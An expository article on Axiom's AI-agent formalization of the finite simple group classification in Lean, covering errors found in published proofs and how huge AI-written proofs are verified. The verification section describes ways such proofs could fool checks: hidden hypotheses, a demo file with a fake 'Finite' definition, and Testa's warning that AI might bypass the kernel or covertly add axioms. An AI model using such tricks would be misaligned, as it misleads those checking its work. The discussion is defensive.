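Three of the four tasks, `divides`, `odd` and `three`, are easy. An agent could finish them in minutes, and the task list would then show the theorem as three-quarters done, even though nearly all the mathematics is in the fourth task, `count`. Its proof in ordinary language took most of a page.

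An agent assigned to `count` might then write dozens of correct lemmas about involutions and cosets without getting any closer to the equation, and a count of lemmas would not reveal the lack of progress. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* charts that eleven-day project's progress by the running total of theorems proved. A chart of that kind could have risen as steeply on 13 October as on any other day.

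Axiom responded by cutting the tasks smaller and requiring agents to explain how the pieces would combine to give the result. For `count`, the pieces could be these:

- There are $g/4-3$ involutions outside the normalizer $N$ of a Sylow 2-subgroup.
- Each of them inverts exactly one of the four subgroups of order 3 in $N$.
- Each of those subgroups is inverted by exactly $c$ involutions, all of them outside $N$.

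Together they give $g/4-3=4c$, the equation in `count`. An agent can check this before anyone has proved any of the pieces. If the agent had forgotten the second item, some involutions might invert two of the subgroups or none, and the equation would not follow. The check would reveal the omission at the start rather than after weeks of work on the other two items.

In Lean, the natural way to write such a plan is to prove the result from the pieces, with `sorry` in place of each piece's proof. The kernel then checks that the pieces imply the result, and each `sorry` is a task. AXLE's documentation lists a command that turns each `sorry` in a file into a separate lemma, which another agent can then prove.

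Logically, `order_sixty` has the same form as a theorem with hidden hypotheses, since both derive a conclusion from assumptions that nobody has yet proved. But `order_sixty` is useful because its four assumptions are on the task list. If the list had an open task for `key`, then `has_involution` would be a legitimate but rather pointless plan for proving Cauchy's theorem. The two remedies therefore support each other, because when agents have to account for how the pieces fit together, an extra assumption shows up as a piece that no one is working on.

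### What people did

Mathematicians at Axiom dealt with the main obstacles in the proof, and engineers kept the system of agents running. The website lists 31 contributors. It credits 26 with engineering and eight with mathematics, including four who did both, and lists Letong Hong separately as principal investigator. All four core contributors did engineering, and two also did mathematics. The list doesn't include hours, so it shows only roughly how the effort was divided. But having more engineers than mathematicians fits an account in which two of the three main difficulties, slow checking and badly sized tasks, were in organizing the work.

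With 31 people and dozens of agents, the project was also much less autonomous than the runs in which AxiomProver works on one problem by itself. The agents wrote the code and made most of the small decisions about which lemmas to prove. People made the larger decisions about the project as a whole, which an agent working on one task has no reason to consider. They had to decide when to discard code that looked finished, see that the build system needed replacing in the middle of the project, and recognize that a day of heavy activity had achieved very little.

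People were also needed when the published mathematics was wrong. Dividing Walter's argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem into smaller tasks could not fix it, because one of the steps the agents had to formalize was false.

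## Repairing errors in the published proof

Lean alone cannot show that a paper is wrong. Its kernel checks a Lean proof against a Lean statement and has no access to the text that either came from. So when an agent fails to prove a statement, the agent may have missed a proof, the Lean statement may differ from the printed one, or the printed statement may be false.

### Mistakes in a paper and mistakes in translation

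Consider a sentence that could appear in any textbook on group theory: "If $P$ is a 2-group, its centre contains an element other than the identity." A 2-group is a finite group whose order is a power of 2, and its centre consists of the elements that commute with everything. A literal translation into Lean looks like this:

```lean
theorem center_of_two_group {P : Type*} [Group P] [Finite P]
    (h : IsPGroup 2 P) : ∃ z ∈ Subgroup.center P, z ≠ 1 := by
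  sorry
```

No agent can replace this `sorry` with a proof, because the statement is false. The trivial group is a 2-group in Mathlib, since its order is $1=2^0$, but it has no element other than the identity. Adding the assumption `[Nontrivial P]` makes the statement true.

The Lean counterexample alone doesn't show that the book is wrong, because the missing hypothesis may be stated elsewhere. If the first chapter says that all 2-groups are assumed to be nontrivial, the agent has overlooked a convention; otherwise, the book has omitted a hypothesis.

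A formalizer therefore has to take the counterexample back to the paper. Proving in Lean that the counterexample works rules out the possibility that the agent simply failed to find a proof. The formalizer then describes the counterexample in the paper's terms and checks it against every condition that applies at that point, including the hypotheses at the start of the section and the definitions in the works the author cites. It also helps to check how the paper uses the result later. If the author only applies the sentence above to nontrivial groups, the missing condition was probably an oversight, and adding it does no harm.

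This method finds false statements, but it can easily miss a bad proof of a true statement, because an agent may prove the statement in some other way and never notice the hole in the published argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that people often confuse: finding any Lean proof of a theorem whose statement is already correctly translated, and faithfully translating a whole text, including its arguments. Success at the first task does not show that the written proof was right. In one of their examples, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, they found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

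Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their theorem is about all possible texts, so two group theorists can still agree on what a particular lemma means. But it suggests that people will always have to judge some cases.

Axiom's project was mainly the first of these tasks. The agents followed the papers to prove the headline statement, so the project's list of errata records only the mistakes they noticed along the way. They did not audit all 15,000 pages, and a paper missing from the list may still contain a faulty proof.

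### Hundreds of small errors and 34 larger ones

虎嗅网, whose references include a post by project mathematician Ken Ono, reports that the agents logged hundreds of anomalies. Most were misprints, errors in tables and dropped hypotheses. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, which are the anomalies it considered substantial and had to resolve.

The boundary between the two groups is not entirely clear. 机器之心 counts some misprints and missing conditions among the 34, while Axiom's announcement contrasts the 34 with such minor errors. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a missing condition can be trivial in one paper and serious in another. Самойлова reports that the 34 include statements with counterexamples, which implies that not all of them are false theorems.

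If "hundreds" means between 200 and 500, there was one anomaly for every 30 to 75 pages of the original proof. There was about one noteworthy deviation for every 440 pages.

Errors of the three minor kinds are routine in this subject. *Corrections to the ATLAS of Finite Groups*, a list of mistakes in a standard reference work on simple groups, has examples of each. In a construction of the group $G_2(3)$, a vector printed as $e_i$ should be $3e_i$. The table for $\mathrm{PSL}(2,25)$ gives one maximal subgroup of a related group incorrectly. The definition of a set of points used to construct the Suzuki group $\mathrm{Sz}(8)$ omits the condition that $x$ and $y$ must be 0 when the coordinate $t$ is 0, and the entry for $\mathrm{Sz}(32)$ omits the same condition.

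A misprint often makes a statement false in nearly every case, so an agent discovers it quickly and can usually guess what the author meant. A wrong table entry affects a single group and may go unnoticed until a proof deals with that group. A statement with a dropped hypothesis is true except in a few unusual cases. Adding the hypothesis is easy, but the agent then has to check that it holds everywhere the author uses the result.

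Group theorists who correct their own work also distinguish between these levels. Craven sorts the corrections in *On Tensor Products of Simple Modules for Simple Groups, Errata* into four types, from least to most serious. Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues keep an errata list for the second-generation volumes, and in the 2022 version they thank 18 people by name for finding mistakes.

An error's importance depends on whether a later step relies on the part that is wrong, not on the error's size on the page. According to Xena, a sign error led to the retraction of three of the mathematics papers that OpenAI had released without Lean code. In its announcement, Axiom promised to publish its full list of errors in consultation with group theorists whose work the classification rests on, and the project's website has a page for it.

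### An equality in the quasithin proof

One of the larger problems was in Aschbacher and Smith's work on quasithin groups, which in 2004 had closed the best-known gap in the classification. A lemma in that work equates two quantities. 机器之心 reports that an agent found a counterexample in the group $\mathrm{SL}(2,5)$, where one of the quantities is 1 but would have to be 2 for the lemma to hold.

$\mathrm{SL}(2,5)$ consists of the 120 two-by-two matrices of determinant 1 over the field with five elements. Its quotient $\mathrm{PSL}(2,5)$ is isomorphic to $A_5$. A matrix of determinant 1 whose square is the identity $I$ must be $I$ or $-I$, so $-I$ is the only involution in $\mathrm{SL}(2,5)$. In $A_5$, the involutions $(1\,2)(3\,4)$ and $(1\,3)(2\,4)$ are distinct and commute. The largest number of independent commuting involutions is 1 in $\mathrm{SL}(2,5)$ and 2 in $A_5$.

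机器之心 does not identify the two quantities in the lemma, and they may be unrelated to this count. But the count shows how an equation that holds for a simple group can fail for a slightly larger group built from it. Authors thinking of the simple group can easily overlook the difference.

Replacing the equality with an inequality makes the lemma true. The difficulty was that a later argument had used the equality. Here is a schematic version of such a step, with $a$ and $b$ for the two quantities:

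```lean
theorem later_step (a b : ℕ)
    (from_lemma : a = b) (hb : b = 2) : a ≠ 1 := by
  omega
```

The command `omega` proves simple facts about whole numbers. Here it proves that $a$ cannot be 1, so we can ignore that case in the later argument. If we weaken `from_lemma` to `a ≤ b`, then `omega` fails, because $a=1$ and $b=2$ satisfy both assumptions. We then have to deal with the case $a=1$.

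Axiom's team did this by extending an earlier argument to cover the affected cases. The repair needed new mathematics, but apparently no new idea. Finding what needed repair was easier in Lean than it would have been on paper. Someone correcting the printed proof has to search 1,221 pages for arguments that use the equality, perhaps without mentioning it. In Lean, any proof that depends on the equality stops compiling when the lemma changes, so only the proofs that fail need attention.

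### Unbalanced groups

The error that took the most work to repair was in Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A finite group $G$ is unbalanced if $O(C_G(t))$ is not contained in $O(G)$ for some involution $t$. For example, $A_7$ is unbalanced because $(5\,6\,7)$ generates $O(C_{A_7}(t))$ for $t=(1\,2)(3\,4)$.

Other odd numbers of cards give similar examples. Let $t$ swap all but three of the cards in pairs. The cyclic shifts of the other three cards then form a normal subgroup of order 3 in the centralizer of $t$. With 11 cards, $t$ makes four swaps, so it is an even shuffle and $A_{11}$ is unbalanced. With 9 cards, $t$ makes three swaps and is odd, so the group $S_9$ of all shuffles of nine cards is unbalanced, even though $A_9$ is balanced. With an even number of cards, no involution leaves exactly three in place, so this source of imbalance disappears.

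The groups $G = \mathrm{PSL}(2,q)$, with $q$ odd and greater than 3, are a second family of examples. The centralizer $C_G(t)$ of an involution $t$ is dihedral of order $q-1$ or $q+1$, whichever is divisible by 4. The order of $O(C_G(t))$ is the largest odd divisor of that number.

| $q$ | Order of $C_G(t)$ in $\mathrm{PSL}(2,q)$ | Order of $O(C_G(t))$ | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 1 | yes |
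| 11 | 12 | 3 | no |
| 19 | 20 | 5 | no |
| 31 | 32 | 1 | yes |
| 49 | 48 | 3 | no |

The balanced groups in the table have $q=7$ and $q=31$, which are both *Mersenne primes* (primes one less than a power of 2). In these groups the centralizer has 2-power order, so it has no nontrivial subgroup of odd order.

### What the theorem concludes

The theorem uses *2-components*, which are slightly more general than components. A 2-component of a finite group is a subgroup $J$ that has no nontrivial abelian quotient and becomes a component after taking the quotient by $O(J)$. There must also be a chain of subgroups from $J$ up to the whole group, each normal in the next.

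A 2-component need not be a component. For example, the lists of five numbers from the field with three elements that add up to 0 form a group of order 81 under addition, and $A_5$ acts on this group by rearranging the five positions. Combining the two groups gives a 2-component $J$ of order $81\cdot 60=4{,}860$. Dividing $J$ by $O(J)$, the group of lists, leaves $A_5$, but $J$ is not a component because the lists do not commute with the rearrangements.

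Gilman and Solomon (1979), in *Finite Groups with Small Unbalancing 2-Components*, give the theorem in its general form, when it was still a conjecture. Suppose that $t$ is an involution in a finite group $G$ and that $O(C_G(t))$ does not lie inside $O(G)$. Then $G$ has a 2-component $L$ such that $O(C_G(t))$ acts nontrivially on the simple quotient of $L$. This simple quotient is one of the following:

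- a group of Lie type over a field of odd order
- an alternating group of odd degree
- $\mathrm{PSL}(3,4)$
- the sporadic group of Held

When $G$ is simple, $L$ must be $G$ itself, so the conclusion is that $G$ is on this list. *Finite Groups Admitting an Automorphism Trivial on a Sylow 2-Subgroup*, written as the proof neared completion, describes the conjecture as a classification of the simple groups with an involution $t$ for which $O(C_G(t))$ is nontrivial.

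The classification needs the theorem in the component branch. In 1973 Thompson, inspired by Aschbacher's theorem on standard components, conjectured that if $H$ is the normalizer of a nontrivial 2-subgroup of a simple group $G$, then every 2-component of $H$ commutes with $O(H)$. This became known as the *B-conjecture*. If $J$ is such a 2-component, its odd-order part $O(J)$ lies in $O(H)$, so $J$ commutes with $O(J)$. Then $O(J)$ is central in $J$, and $J$ is a genuine component. Groups like the one of order 4,860 above therefore cannot occur as 2-components of $H$, and Aschbacher's method for finding a standard component can be applied to the components that do occur.

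Conversations in 1974 among Aschbacher, David Goldschmidt, Thompson and Walter led to the Unbalanced Group Conjecture, which implies the B-conjecture by a short argument. Gilman and Solomon explain that the more general conjecture was easier to attack because it lends itself to induction. Unless an unbalanced group $G$ already satisfies the conjecture, it contains commuting involutions $a$ and $x$ and a 2-component $J$ of $C_G(a)$ such that $x$ and some elements of the odd-order group $O(C_G(x))$ act nontrivially on the simple quotient of $J$.

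$A_{11}$ illustrates this pattern, although it already satisfies the conjecture. Let $a=(1\,2)(3\,4)$ and $x=(1\,2)(3\,4)(5\,6)(7\,8)$. The even shuffles of cards 5 to 11 form a component $J \cong A_7$ of the centralizer of $a$. The odd-order part of the centralizer of $x$ is generated by $(9\,10\,11)$. Since $x$ acts on cards 5 to 11 as $(5\,6)(7\,8)$, $J$ is unbalanced for the same reason as $A_{11}$. In a smallest counterexample, the simple quotient of such a component $J$ is therefore already on the list, and the task is to find which larger groups $G$ can contain $J$ in this way.

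Several people divided up the possibilities for $J$. Burgoyne (1977), in *Finite Groups with Chevalley-Type Components*, completed an argument that Thompson had sketched for groups of Lie type other than $\mathrm{PSL}(2,q)$. Aschbacher and Solomon dealt with alternating groups of degree 9 and above. Gilman and Solomon worked on the small cases, $\mathrm{PSL}(2,q)$, $A_7$ and $\mathrm{PSL}(3,4)$. They also showed how the results would combine to prove the whole conjecture once a few remaining problems about standard components were solved.

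### The false step in Walter's proof

Walter's 1986 paper, which Axiom's agents were following, gives a separate proof. In a crucial step, Walter starts with a group $K$ in a particular family of simple groups, takes an involution that acts on $K$ as an automorphism, and looks at the simple part of the involution's centralizer in $K$. He assumes that the family is *closed* under this operation, meaning that the smaller simple group also belongs to the family.

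Closure is useful in an induction that moves from the centralizer of one involution to the centralizer of another and requires identifying the simple groups that occur there. If the family is closed, a theorem about its members still applies after each move.

Axiom's agents found that the family is not closed. Their counterexample starts with $K=\mathrm{PSL}(2,49)$, which is in the family. The map $x\mapsto x^7$ on the field with 49 elements is its own inverse and fixes only the subfield with 7 elements, just as complex conjugation fixes only the real numbers. Applying this map to every entry of a matrix gives an automorphism $\sigma$ of $K$ of order 2.

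The centralizer of $\sigma$ in $K$ consists of the elements that $\sigma$ fixes. In $\mathrm{PSL}(2,49)$, a matrix $M$ and its negative represent the same element, so $\sigma$ fixes that element if it sends $M$ to either $M$ or $-M$.

If $\sigma(M)=M$, all the entries of $M$ lie in the field with 7 elements. These matrices form $\mathrm{PSL}(2,7)$, of order 168.

If $\sigma(M)=-M$, let $i$ be a square root of $-1$ in the larger field. The smaller field has no such square root, and $i^7=-i$. So $M=iN$ for some matrix $N$ with entries in the smaller field, and since $M$ has determinant 1, $N$ has determinant $-1$. One example is

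$$M=\begin{pmatrix} i & 0\\ 0 & -i\end{pmatrix}.$$

There are 168 elements of this kind as well.

These 336 elements form $\mathrm{PGL}(2,7)$, the group of invertible two-by-two matrices over the field with 7 elements, where matrices that differ by a scalar factor count as the same. Its simple part is $\mathrm{PSL}(2,7)$. 虎嗅网 reports that Walter's family explicitly excludes this group because 7 is a Mersenne prime. The operation therefore takes a group in the family to one outside it.

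The exclusion is reasonable, since $\mathrm{PSL}(2,7)$ is balanced, as the table above shows. But a balanced group can occur inside an unbalanced one in exactly the position that matters for the induction. The calculation also works for any larger Mersenne prime $p$, with $\mathrm{PSL}(2,p^2)$ in place of $\mathrm{PSL}(2,49)$. If Walter's family excludes $\mathrm{PSL}(2,p)$ for all such $p$, there are also counterexamples for $p=31$, $p=127$ and so on.

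None of this would have surprised a specialist in the 1970s. Gilman and Solomon quote a theorem of Richard Foote and Morton Harris that lists the possible groups $G$ when $J$ is a maximal 2-component of type $\mathrm{PSL}(2,q)$. The first entry is $\mathrm{PSL}(2,q^2)$ with a field automorphism. For $q=7$, this is the agents' counterexample, and it was in print seven years before Walter's paper. Walter presumably knew the general fact too, but overlooked what it implied for the few values of $q$ he had excluded.

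### Why the theorem survived

$\mathrm{PSL}(2,49)$ and $\mathrm{PSL}(2,7)$ show that Walter's family lacks a property he needed, but both groups are consistent with the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A counterexample to the theorem would be an unbalanced group whose imbalance does not come from any of the simple groups on the theorem's list. Both groups are on that list because they are groups of Lie type over fields of odd order.

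The conclusion of a proof with a false step may still be true. For example, cancelling the 6s in $16/64$ is an invalid method that gives the correct answer, $1/4$. After the agents found the false step in Walter's paper, someone relying only on that paper would have had no proof of the theorem, but also no reason to think it was false.

Axiom Math's *Selected publications*, the company's annotated list of its papers, notes that other proofs remain valid and that the error does not affect the classification. The route that Gilman and Solomon described in 1979 cannot depend on Walter's mistake, because it predates his paper. But the error left a gap in the route that Axiom had chosen, so Axiom needed a replacement that its agents could formalize.

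### Maximal 2-components

Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon, who had spent decades on this part of the subject and were still working on it. In a 2025 paper, they analyse a configuration that produces imbalance in the second-generation proof. The approach to the repair came from a theory of maximal 2-components that Solomon had published in 1976.

Gilman and Solomon's paper includes the main definition, that of a maximal 2-component. Let $a$ and $b$ be commuting involutions in $G$, let $J$ be a 2-component of $C_G(a)$, and suppose that $b$ commutes with $J$, apart from an odd-order part. Then $J$ is closely related to some 2-component $K$ of $C_G(b)$, written $J\to K$. In the simplest case, $K$ contains $J$, again apart from odd-order parts. The simple quotient of $K$ may be the same as that of $J$ or larger. $J$ is *maximal* if no chain of such steps leads from $J$ to a 2-component with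 a different simple quotient.

In $A_{13}$, take

$$a=(1\,2)(3\,4)(5\,6)(7\,8), \qquad b=(1\,2)(3\,4).$$

The even shuffles of cards 9 to 13 form a copy of $A_5$, which is a component $J$ of the centralizer of $a$. Every element of $J$ commutes with $b$, and the centralizer of $b$ has a larger component $K$, a copy of $A_9$ that shuffles cards 5 to 13. So $J\to K$, and $J$ is not maximal. $K$ is maximal, because any involution that commutes with all of $K$ moves only the first four cards, and its centralizer again has the component $K$. In any finite group, such a chain eventually reaches a maximal 2-component, since the simple quotients cannot keep growing.

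The same definition makes sense of Walter's counterexample. Extend $\mathrm{PSL}(2,49)$ by the automorphism $\sigma$, and add one more involution $z$ that commutes with everything. The centralizer of $\sigma$ has the component $\mathrm{PSL}(2,7)$. The centralizer of $z$ is the whole group, and its component is $\mathrm{PSL}(2,49)$. So

$$\mathrm{PSL}(2,7)\to\mathrm{PSL}(2,49),$$

and only the larger component is maximal. Walter's closure claim is about the step in the opposite direction, from the larger group to the smaller one, where the simple group can change to one outside the family. An argument that starts with a maximal 2-component and follows the arrows does not have this problem, because the simple quotient stays the same.

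### The new theorem

机器之心 describes the new result, "Preservation of simple tops", as a proof that the relevant simple group is preserved when one compares certain subgroups, under the conditions the argument requires. The "simple top" of a 2-component $J$ naturally means its simple quotient, which Gilman and Solomon write as $J/Z^*(J)$. The subgroup $Z^*(J)$ consists of the elements of $J$ that become central after division by $O(J)$. The simple top of the group of order 4,860 above is $A_5$. So is that of $\mathrm{SL}(2,5)$, because dividing by its centre $\{I, -I\}$ gives $A_5$.

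In this notation, a result that preserves simple tops when passing from $J$ to $K$ has the conclusion

$$J/Z^*(J)\cong K/Z^*(K).$$

This cannot hold for every pair of related 2-components, as $A_{13}$ shows, so the theorem needs hypotheses that rule out a step like the one from $A_5$ to $A_9$. Where they hold, the new argument does not need closure, because a simple top that does not change between two subgroups stays in the same family.

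Axiom combined the theorem with results already in the literature to obtain the form of the Unbalanced Group Theorem that the classification needs. According to Axiom Math, this is the version for simple groups, and AxiomProver formalized that version. Gilman and Solomon's statement covers every finite group, including non-simple groups such as $S_9$. Someone who needs that generality should check the exact Lean statement before citing Axiom's code.

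### Who contributed what

Published accounts differ on who deserves credit, partly because the agents worked under human direction. Axiom Math credits its engineers with finding the counterexamples and its mathematicians with developing the alternative proof. 机器之心 and 虎嗅网 report that the agents found the counterexample. Both accounts can be true if the engineers' agents made the discovery and the engineers recognized its importance.

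According to 虎嗅网, which gives the more detailed account of the repair, people worked out the new route from Solomon's theory after consulting him and Lyons, and AxiomProver then proved the new theorem that way. 虎嗅网 calls this the first time that AI acted as a research collaborator, rather than a checker, in pure mathematics of this kind. The agents did do more than check, since they found a mistake that had been in print for forty years and proved a result that was not in the literature. But the choice of method depended on people who knew which fifty-year-old paper to look at. An agent working only from Walter's paper and its references would have had to search much more widely.

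The repair was also longer than necessary. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter first-generation argument. Axiom still published "Preservation of simple tops" with its full proof, as Theorem 2.3 of its paper. The classification does not need the theorem, but it is a new result about finite groups, and other group theorists may find a use for it.

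## Checking the finished proof

No one will read all 43.1 million lines of Axiom's Lean proof, so outsiders have to check it mostly with software. Xena proposes four questions for judging a Lean proof, especially one that AI wrote: whether the Lean statement matches the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. People have to answer the first by reading definitions, but software can answer the other three.

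The best example of the whole procedure is the checking of an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof on 20 November 2026. Lean's users went through Buzzard's four questions in order and certified the proof as correct the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the individual checks with their running times and memory requirements, which give a good idea of the time and memory the same checks would need for the classification.

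### Compiling the code in isolation

A Lean file can run programs while it compiles, because users can add their own proof commands to the language. Code from a stranger could therefore delete files or read private ones. Before Buzzard compiled Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can touch. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and compiling it required the borrowed 96-core, 500-gigabyte machine.

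If Axiom's files are similar to those of the Fermat proof, the same machine would need more than three times as long to compile them. Memory use would not necessarily grow as much, because the machine compiles only some of the files at once.

A successful build shows that the published files are all there and fit together, which is useful to know because dozens of agents edited the same code. But it proves little about the theorem, because a file that contains `sorry` also compiles, with only a warning.

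The build also has to use the right libraries. A project could come with an altered copy of Mathlib that defines "simple group" in a way that makes the theorem easier to prove. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without errors, then compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files byte for byte with the official versions and found them identical. Someone checking the classification should make the same comparison for Tau Ceti and the Tsinghua library, since Axiom built on both.

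### Auditing the axioms

Running `#print axioms` on the main theorem takes little extra work once the code has compiled. It should list only the three standard axioms. The Riemann proof passed this test for all five of its main theorems. Sutherland also searched the code and its libraries for axiom declarations and found 15, all in Lean's core, so Alpöge's files had added none.

Testa asked in his March slides what a proof of several million lines is worth if it contains an undetected `sorry`. If the code was written in good faith, `#print axioms` will detect any `sorry` the theorem depends on, because it follows the dependencies through every file. But the command runs inside a Lean session that the project's own code may have tampered with. Testa warned that AI might use Lean's *metaprogramming* features, which let programs generate and manipulate Lean code, to bypass the kernel, covertly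 add axioms or alter compiled files.

The remedy is to repeat the audit on an export of the proof. A tool called lean4export writes out every definition, statement and proof term as plain data. An export contains no programs, so nothing in it can interfere with the software that reads it. The export of the Riemann proof is 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 compressed.

### Comparing the statement with a separate copy

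The next file appears to prove that every finite group is solvable. That is false, since $A_5$ is not.

```lean
import Mathlib

namespace Demo

class Finite (G : Type*) : Prop where
  all_equal : ∀ x y : G, x = y

theorem finite_groups_solvable {G : Type*} [Group G] [Finite G] :
    IsSolvable G := by
  have : Subsingleton G := ⟨Finite.all_equal⟩
  infer_instance

end Demo
```

Lean accepts this, and the axiom audit finds nothing wrong. Inside the namespace `Demo`, `Finite` refers to the class defined at the top of the file, which requires any two elements of $G$ to be equal, so the theorem covers only the trivial group. The trick is obvious here, but in a large code base the false definition of `Finite` could be in a file that nobody opens.

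The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, has a tool called *Comparator* that catches this kind of substitution. The person checking writes a short *challenge* file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator builds the challenge and the submitted solution in sandboxes and exports both. It then checks that every definition the statement uses is the same in the two exports, audits the axioms and runs the solution through the kernel. A challenge that used Mathlib's `Finite` would not match the theorem above. Comparator would also reject a theorem with a hidden extra hypothesis, like the ones Axiom's agents produced early in the project.

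Its guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy.
- Nobody has already compiled the solution in the same working copy, because the solution could have altered the challenge.
- The sandbox works.
- The kernel is correct.

The second assumption is easy to violate by accident. Someone who has just compiled the whole project should run Comparator on a fresh machine or in a fresh copy.

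The first assumption was easy to meet for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already had the statement, experts had checked it, and the challenge file imported only Mathlib. Two separate tools, Comparator and a comparison mode in the checker con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

Mathlib has no list of the finite simple groups, so a challenge for the classification needs definitions from somewhere else. It could import Tau Ceti's file and everything that file depends on, or copy only the lines that define the list. Buzzard's post links to one fixed version of the Tau Ceti file, which could serve as the reference copy. A successful comparison would show that Axiom proved Tau Ceti's statement, but that statement is the classification only if the definitions are correct.

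Comparator allows the list to be left blank for the solution to fill in, but its documentation warns that a solution can exploit such gaps. Here the solution could define the list as "all finite simple groups", prove the theorem in one line and pass every automatic check. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a solution supplies a definition.

### Rechecking with another kernel

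The last step is to run the export through a second kernel, a separate program that applies Lean's rules. The main second kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. A mistake in the official kernel then matters only if the second kernel also accepts the bad proof.

Nanoda accepted the Riemann proof in just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. A newer kernel, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. A third, lean4lean, checked the compiled files one by one. Five files exceeded its default step limit and passed when Sutherland raised the limit. Versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, so their failure did not indicate an error in the proof. A more recent version of con-leche accepted it the same evening.

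Rechecking an export is much easier than compiling the code. Sutherland estimates that anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space can run Comparator on the Riemann export, and con-leche needs about half as much memory. Users don't have to trust whoever made the export. If it contains a complete proof of the statement in the challenge file, the kernel will accept it. Compiling the source is necessary only to confirm that the published code produces this proof.

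If these requirements grow in proportion to the number of lines, an export of the classification would take about 150 gigabytes. Comparator would need roughly 250 gigabytes of memory and con-leche 125, which a single rented server can provide. The increase might be smaller, since con-leche counted 1.47 million declarations in the Riemann export and Axiom reports 2.05 million in its code, though the two counts may not include the same things.

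de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, was less optimistic in October. De Moura, who created Lean, wrote that the way external kernels currently work does not scale to the largest code bases. They need a more compact export format, he argued, and the ability to recheck only what has changed. His examples ranged from Mathlib, with 2.5 million lines, to a repository with more than 50 million. Five weeks later, external kernels checked the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof within hours of its release. The classification lies between that and the top of de Moura's range, so it would be a useful test.

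For smaller projects, the whole recheck takes one command. Since version 4.35, `lake check` exports a project and runs the official kernel on it in a sandbox. The `--paranoid` option adds nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and a version of the official kernel with extra protection against memory errors.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

The case for checking a proof with a second kernel became stronger on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof was invalid, but it contained no `sorry` and the official kernel accepted it.

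*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel. The kernel omitted a check when it processed one complicated kind of recursive definition, so it could accept a malformed expression that led to a proof of `False`, from which any statement follows. Lean's logical rules were sound, but the kernel did not apply them fully. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and soon released corrected versions.

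Nanoda had also accepted the Collatz proof. It made the check that the official kernel omitted, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the report. The invalid proof passed both checkers because it exploited both bugs. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for these definitions is a translation of the official code.

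In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who works on the proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence against storing complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the original kernel had missed, and the stored proofs use a great deal of memory. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start either when the first one breaks down. Systems like Isabelle don't need to store proofs because they let only a small protected part of the program create theorems.

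Two days later de Moura reported the kind of case that Paulson had been missing. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched for more mistakes in the official kernel with a security-focused AI system. He found several, and nanoda caught all of them. These came from a deliberate search, so Paulson was still right that no second kernel had exposed an error in a proof submitted in earnest. But the search shows that the two kernels usually fail in different places. Stored proofs also let a stranger check the Riemann proof without running any of Alpöge's code, and that advantage is even greater for a code base the size of Axiom's.

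### Kernels with proofs of their own

Testing can find bugs in a kernel but cannot show that none remain. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO therefore wanted a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes his first attempt, a version of nanoda that justified each step in set theory as it ran. It could handle a good part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

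One correctness proof covers every theorem con-leche will ever check. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory is contradictory. The proof therefore addresses possible flaws in Lean's logic as well as in the program.

The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. It would be a serious problem if that proof exploited a kernel bug, but other kernels can check the same proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program is a more practical concern, since the proof does not cover it. Con-ron is a translation of con-leche into Rust, with a proof that it follows the same method. The two use different compilers, so the same compiler error is unlikely to affect both.

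By early December, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, listed 36 checkers, which it runs on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel reject all 97 invalid proofs, while con-leche rejects 94 and declines the other three. Nine checkers accept at least one invalid proof, so approval from many checkers is weaker evidence than it sounds unless they are reliable and independently written. Speed is much less of an obstacle than it was. The official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, nanoda needs 16 and the fastest checker needs about one.

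### What people have checked for the classification

Cureton and colleagues state that Axiom ran the kernel check itself, and 机器之心 reports that Axiom's repository records a clean axiom audit. The code is public, so anyone with a large enough machine could repeat both checks and find out if either result was misreported.

As of early December 2026, there was no known outside build of the whole project, and no known Comparator run, recheck with another kernel or community certification like the one for the Riemann hypothesis. Popov and Rastelli's moonshine project is an outside test of one part of the code, but most of the classification doesn't involve the Monster.

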